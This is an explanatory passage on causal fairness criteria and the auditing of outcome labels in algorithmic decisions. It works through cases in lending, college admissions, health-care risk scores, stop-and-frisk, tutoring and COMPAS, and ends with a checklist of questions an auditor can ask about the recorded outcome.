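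Some statisticians hold that only things someone could change can be causes, a view Paul Holland summed up as "no causation without manipulation". *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) discusses the difficulty this creates for race, since changing a person's race can mean several things. The same difficulty arises in Anthis and Veitch's example of Bob.

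One solution is to study perceived race. Researchers have, for example, changed the names on job applications or hidden applicants' appearance from the people judging them. This gives the causal question a clear meaning, but it measures only how decision-makers react to race, not how race affected an applicant's schooling or credit history, the source of most of the indirect effect. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly propose intervening on proxies, such as names or languages spoken at home, instead of on race.

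Another approach, causal decomposition, considers an intervention on a third variable instead of on group membership. It estimates how much of a gap would remain if the groups no longer differed in that variable. *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications* (2026) contrasts this with the older Oaxaca–Blinder method from economics, which measures how much of a gap is associated with differences in a variable and doesn't consider any intervention. For lending, causal decomposition might estimate how much of the gap in repayment would disappear if both groups had the same access to savings accounts. A policymaker could act on the answer, and the analysis doesn't require imagining a person of a different race. The analyst must still assume that no hidden cause affects both access to savings accounts and repayment.

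### Fair policies that nobody prefers

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a different objection that applies even if the graph is correct and complete. They simulate a college with 100,000 applicants in two racial groups. One group has had fewer educational opportunities, and so has lower average preparation and test scores. The college knows only each applicant's race and test score, and has a limited number of places. The decision-makers all value graduates and diversity but disagree about how much diversity matters.

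For each causal definition of fairness tested in the simulation, the best policy that satisfies it admits fewer people from the disadvantaged group and produces fewer graduates than some alternative policy. Every decision-maker in the simulation would prefer the alternative.

Counterfactual fairness does worst, because it forces the college to hold a lottery. It requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of the people the applicant might have been in the other group. For the applicant with the highest chance, all of those people must have the same chance, since no one has a higher one to raise the average. In the simulation, a change of race could lead to any test score, so every applicant must have the same chance. If the college also knew applicants' ages, which race doesn't affect, it could admit people by age but not by test score. The argument fails if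 a change of race would shift every applicant's score by the same fixed amount, because the college could then set thresholds that differ by that amount. Real effects are unlikely to be so uniform.

Another of the definitions, *counterfactual equalized odds*, requires equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and equal rates among those who would not. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, for almost every possible population, policies that satisfy it are worse for every decision-maker in the class. The reasoning goes as follows:

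1. All the decision-makers rank applicants within a group in the same order. Any policy that they could not all improve on must therefore use one threshold per group.
2. Equal rates among the applicants who would not graduate tie one group's threshold to the other's.
3. The number of places then fixes both thresholds.
4. Nothing is left to adjust, so the rates among applicants who would graduate can be equal only by coincidence.

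The argument doesn't depend on causes, and a version of it has been proved for ordinary equalized odds. The lottery in the lending example with scores illustrates the argument. Under equalized odds, the bank approves 300 repayers and 100 defaulters in group 0. If it instead gave those 400 loans to group 0's highest scorers, about 317 would go to repayers and 83 to defaulters, and nothing would change for group 1.

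"Worse for everyone" here means worse for every decision-maker with preferences of this kind. Some applicants gain from the constrained policy, including 17 defaulters in the lending example who would otherwise be refused. The class of preferences also leaves out people who object to race affecting a decision by certain routes, whatever the results. They are the most likely to want a causal criterion, and for them the theorem shows what results they would give up by following their principle.

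The theorem also concerns exact equality and does not quantify the loss. Allowing some tolerance can remove the conflict the proof relies on, as in the lending example.

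## When the recorded outcome is itself distorted

Equalized odds compares people who have the same recorded outcome, so any fault in the record carries over into the comparison. In the advertising example, true positive rates were equal when the outcome was occupation but differed by 19 points when it was clicks, although the rule stayed the same.

In *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues looked for three faults in commonly used fairness benchmark datasets that were tied to a real decision. In 69% of them, the label was a stand-in for what the decision-maker cared about. In 85%, the data left out some of the relevant people, and in 85%, a separate policy of the institution could have changed the outcome. Every dataset had at least one fault, and about 60% had all three.

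### The wrong target

American health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one such score for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The developer had trained it to predict medical costs, which depend on more than illness:

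illness → cost ← access to care ← race

Care for Black patients costs $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The likely reasons include poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

The score looked fair as a prediction of cost. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

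The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital could not reach that figure by retraining alone, because the simulation uses patients' actual conditions and a model can only predict them. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted cost and 26.7% if it predicted chronic conditions.

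Obermeyer and colleagues don't report error rates for cost, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. Black patients were 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so the score selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. Black patients' average costs were also slightly higher. If the score predicted cost equally well for both groups, its true and false positive rates for high cost would probably have been similar for the two groups or higher for Black patients. An auditor might have concluded that the score was fair or even favoured Black patients, and post-processing could then have moved places to white patients.

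A model that perfectly predicts the wrong target can satisfy equalized odds and still be unfair. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 patients in each group have serious needs. Among those with serious needs, 240 of the 300 white patients and 150 of the 300 Black patients have high costs. In each group, 70 of the other 700 patients also have high costs. A model that selects exactly the high-cost patients has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0% for cost in both groups, but its TPR for need is 80% for white patients and 50% for Black patients.

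To detect this fault, an auditor needs a second measure of what the decision is about, at least for a sample of people. Obermeyer and colleagues used diagnoses and laboratory results to compare the health of Black and white patients with the same score. When the manufacturer changed the label to an index combining health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, fell by 84% in national data.

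The same problem arises wherever an institution's attention affects the record. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) gives the example of rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending, and warns that a model that is accurate for the stand-in may be inaccurate for the true outcome if the errors are not random. In an example from *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), a model trained on doctors' diabetes diagnoses underestimates risk for everyone, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, perhaps because they are less likely to have been diagnosed.

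### Outcomes that nobody recorded

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose its loan officers used to decide on the basis of a credit rating and the applicant's group:

group → approval ← rating → repayment

The bank's repayment records cover only approved applicants, and approval is a collider. Restricting the data to approved applicants therefore opens a path between group and rating, even if the two are unrelated among all applicants. Conditioning on repayment doesn't block this path, so a model that uses the rating can have unequal error rates in the records but equal error rates among all applicants.

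Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants and a new model approves everyone with a high rating. The officers also approved all the high-rated applicants, but they approved half of the low-rated applicants in group 0 and only a tenth of those in group 1.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| High-rated: repay / default | 320 / 80 | 320 / 80 |
| Low-rated: repay / default | 180 / 420 | 180 / 420 |
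| Low-rated with a past loan: repaid / defaulted | 90 / 210 | 18 / 42 |
| True TPR and FPR of the new model | 64%, 16% | 64%, 16% |
| TPR and FPR in the records | 78%, 28% | 95%, 66% |

The model treats the groups identically, but in the records it appears to favour group 1, because the officers screened out most of the group 1 repayers whom the model would reject. If the bank enforces equal opportunity, the lowest-loss adjustment according to its records is to withdraw 18% of group 1's approvals at random. This lowers group 1's true TPR to 53%, 11 points below group 0's, and so harms the group that the officers had already treated more harshly.

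Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, call this pattern "bias in, bias out". They prove that if past decision-makers gave one group more benefit of the doubt, then under certain conditions a model adjusted to be fair on the resulting records will still disadvantage the other group. If inclusion in the records depends on group alone, as when the bank lost half of group 1's repayment records at random, the error rates are unaffected. They can become distorted when inclusion also depends on applicants' features, and it can be hard to guess which group will be disadvantaged. In credit card data, leaving out people with the lowest incomes led to adjustments that disadvantaged younger people, while leaving out those with the lowest income per dependent led to adjustments that disadvantaged older people.

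They also tested the idea on New York's stop-and-frisk records, which cover only people whom the police stopped. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and set thresholds so that it would target 11% of innocent people in every racial group in the records. They then reweighted the records to resemble the city's population. The estimated rate was still 11% for non-Hispanic white people, but 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people. The reweighting adjusts only for race and police precinct, and assumes that the people stopped otherwise resemble their neighbours, although the model's inputs include the officers' reasons for suspicion. The direction of the gaps is therefore more credible than their exact size.

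#### Detecting and repairing the gap

If the bank has kept the rejected applications, it can compare the groups' approval rates at the same rating without needing any outcomes. Here it would find that officers approved 50% of low-rated applicants in group 0 and 10% in group 1. It can then weight each borrower by 1 ÷ the approval rate for applicants with the same group and rating. Each low-rated borrower counts as 2 in group 0 and 10 in group 1, which gives 180 repayers and 420 defaulters in each group and recovers the true rates.

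This works only if the officers had some chance of approving every kind of applicant and used no relevant information outside the file. Suppose they chose group 1's 60 low-rated borrowers partly by their references, which the bank did not record, and 30 of them repaid instead of 18. After weighting, the bank would estimate 300 low-rated repayers instead of 180, and a TPR for group 1 of 52% instead of 64%. The estimate is also noisy because the bank is using 60 borrowers to represent 600 applicants.

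An auditor who doesn't trust the weights can calculate the range of possible TPRs instead. The bank does not know how many of group 1's 540 rejected applicants would have repaid. If none would have, the group's TPR is 95%, and if all would have, it is 36%. For group 0 the range is 45% to 78%. Assuming that between 20% and 40% of rejected applicants would have repaid narrows the ranges to 58–72% for group 1 and 60–68% for group 0. Either group's TPR could still be about 10 points higher than the other's.

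*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) warns against two shortcuts. The first is to audit a model only on the people it approved. Everyone in that sample has a prediction of 1, so the TPR is 100% in every group and the gap is always zero. The second is to fill in the missing outcomes with predictions. In the example, if the bank overestimated the repayment rate by 10 percentage points among the 600 people in one group whom the new model rejects, it would count 60 too many repayers and measure a TPR of 57% instead of 64%. An algorithm could also learn to narrow the measured gap by exploiting these errors.

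The most reliable remedy is to lend to a small random sample of applicants whom the model would reject and see whether they repay. Some will default, which will lose the bank money and harm those borrowers.

### Decisions that change the outcome

An institution can also alter the outcome before anyone records it. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a bank that has a fair approval model but sets interest rates with an older one. If the older model leads the bank to charge one group higher rates, that group will default more often, and the bank will attribute the difference to the applicants.

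The opposite happens when the institution helps people it considers at risk:

features → help → outcome ← features

A student who passed only because of a tutor appears in the records as having passed. A model trained on those records learns to rate such students as low risk. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) points out that better labels alone cannot fix this. A hospital that measures illness perfectly still needs to know how ill the patient would have been without treatment.

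Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, illustrate the effect on equalized odds with a school district that assigns tutors. Outcome 1 here means failing, and prediction 1 means that the model flags the student as needing a tutor. Teachers have been giving tutors to 60% of the students who need one in group 0, the minority, and to 40% in group 1. The model satisfies equalized odds on the recorded outcomes, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in both groups. If tutoring rescues 80% of the students who would otherwise fail, the results are:

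| Per 100 students who would fail without a tutor | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a tutor | 60 | 40 |
| Had a tutor and passed | 48 | 32 |
| Failed | 52 | 68 |
| Flagged by the model | 46 | 58 |

The model misses more of the students who need help in group 0 because that group had received more effective help. If the district tutors only the students the model flags, the share of group 0's needy students with a tutor falls from 60% to 46%.

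#### Counterfactual equalized odds

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, proposed replacing the recorded outcome with the one that would occur without the intervention, written Y⁰. Counterfactual equalized odds requires

S ⊥ A | Y⁰, where S is the prediction.

In the example, the model must therefore flag equal shares of each group's students who would fail without a tutor, and equal shares of those who would pass without one. The counterfactual changes the decision, not the person's race, so it avoids the question of what it would mean for Bob to have been white.

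Mishler and colleagues adapted Hardt and colleagues' post-processing to this criterion. The linear program has the same form, with a chosen tolerance for the gaps. The new difficulty is that nobody observes Y⁰ for people who received the intervention, so the method needs three assumptions:

- Each person's recorded outcome is the one that follows from the decision they received, and other people's decisions don't affect it.
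- Everyone had some chance of receiving no intervention.
- Among people with the same group, recorded features and prediction, the intervention was unrelated to Y⁰.

The analyst then fits two models. One estimates μ, the chance of a bad outcome without the intervention. The other estimates π, the chance of receiving the intervention. Together they give each person a value

φ = μ + (1 − D) ÷ (1 − π) × (Y − μ),

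where D is 1 for people who received the intervention and 0 for the rest. For a tutored student, φ is simply the estimate μ. For an untutored student, it corrects μ using what actually happened, and the correction is larger if most similar students had tutors. A group's counterfactual FPR is the average of S × (1 − φ) divided by the average of 1 − φ.

This estimator is *doubly robust*, meaning its error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so two fairly good models give a much better estimate than either would alone. The analyst should fit the models on one part of the data and calculate the averages on another.

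Mishler and colleagues applied the method to ProPublica's COMPAS data, treating defendants as released if they left jail within three days. The outcome was a new arrest within two years. They allowed gaps of up to 5 percentage points.

| | Black defendants, before → after | White defendants, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual FPR | 43% → 39% | 24% → 42% |
| Counterfactual FNR | 30% → 36% | 53% → 41% |

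The method changed 9% of the ratings and raised the overall error rate from 36% to 39%. It also clearly levelled down, since White defendants who would not be rearrested if released became far more likely to get a high-risk rating, while the rate for Black defendants in the same position barely fell.

The researchers present this as an illustration, not a finding about COMPAS. Their data contain only gender, age, prior crimes and the seriousness of the charge, and a judge setting bail probably knows more. If that extra knowledge also predicts rearrest, the third assumption fails and the counterfactual rates are wrong.

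The assumptions were more plausible in their other test, on over 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with more than 1,000 features. The predictor already had small gaps, and the method left it almost unchanged when the two kinds of error were weighted similarly. But the adjusted predictor flagged almost nobody when false alarms were weighted over 1.5 times as heavily as missed cases, and it flagged everyone when missed cases were weighted over twice as heavily as false alarms. The lender that rejects all applicants in the earlier examples has the same problem. The researchers suggest building the constraint into training instead.

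### What to expect when the outcome is sound

Even with a sound outcome, a good model will usually have unequal error rates. The six causal graphs that Pfohl and colleagues studied also indicate what might explain a gap. Four of them describe simple differences between groups:

| Name | What differs between the groups | Hold this fixed to remove the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The features, but not the chance of the outcome given the features | The features |
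| Outcome shift | The chance of the outcome given the features, but not the features | The score |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is, but not the features given the outcome | The outcome |
| Presentation shift | The features given the outcome, but not how common the outcome is | The score |

Of the remaining two graphs, one combines covariate shift with outcome shift, and the other combines label shift with presentation shift. The score explains the gap in both of these too. The rows for features and outcome assume a model that ignores group membership, and the rows for the score assume the best possible model that uses group membership. The credit-rating example is a case of covariate shift, which is why giving the groups the same mix of ratings made their error rates equal.

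Pfohl and colleagues checked these predictions on simulated data, using 50,000 people to train each model and 20,000 to test it, and the results generally matched. They also used Californian census records, for which nobody knows the true graph. Adding race and ethnicity improved predictions of public health insurance for nearly every group, which is evidence against covariate shift. The improvement was much smaller for predictions of income.

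For the controlled comparison, they recommend using knowledge of how the data arose to decide what to hold fixed. Holding the score fixed amounts to a test of calibration and has the same weaknesses.

They also analyze data that leave people out. If inclusion depends only on the group and the recorded features, the best possible score that uses both stays calibrated for the whole population. The bank whose officers judged by group and rating therefore has correct estimates of repayment, although the error rates in its records are wrong. If inclusion depends on the outcome, the score may not be calibrated. An auditor who doesn't know what caused such a distortion cannot detect it from the data alone.

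### Questions to ask about Y

An auditor should therefore investigate the outcome before calculating any gap, and these questions are a good start:

1. If the model predicted Y perfectly, would the institution be helping or approving the right people? In the health-care study, the answer was no.
2. Who writes the outcome down, and could they be more likely to record it for one group? Arrests, diagnoses and reports of late payment all depend on someone's attention.
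3. Is there a second measure of the same thing, even for a few hundred people? If so, does it differ between groups among people with the same recorded outcome?
4. Whose outcomes are missing, and who decided that? Compare the groups' chances of being in the records at each level of the main features.
5. What did the institution do between the prediction and the outcome? Ask for interest rates, payment plans, tutoring or treatment by group, and check whether people just past the cut-off for help did better than those just short of it.
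6. How wrong would Y have to be to reverse the conclusion?

Fawkes and colleagues provide software for the last question. The auditor draws the suspected fault as a graph and sets a limit on the fault's size, and the program calculates the range of gaps consistent with the data. The program needs only the joint distribution of group, outcome and prediction, and can combine several faults. Across the benchmark datasets, demographic parity was the least sensitive to these faults and equal precision was among the most sensitive. Realistic faults often made the range so wide that the measured gap was uninformative. In that case, the auditor should report the range and put the remaining effort into getting a better outcome measure.
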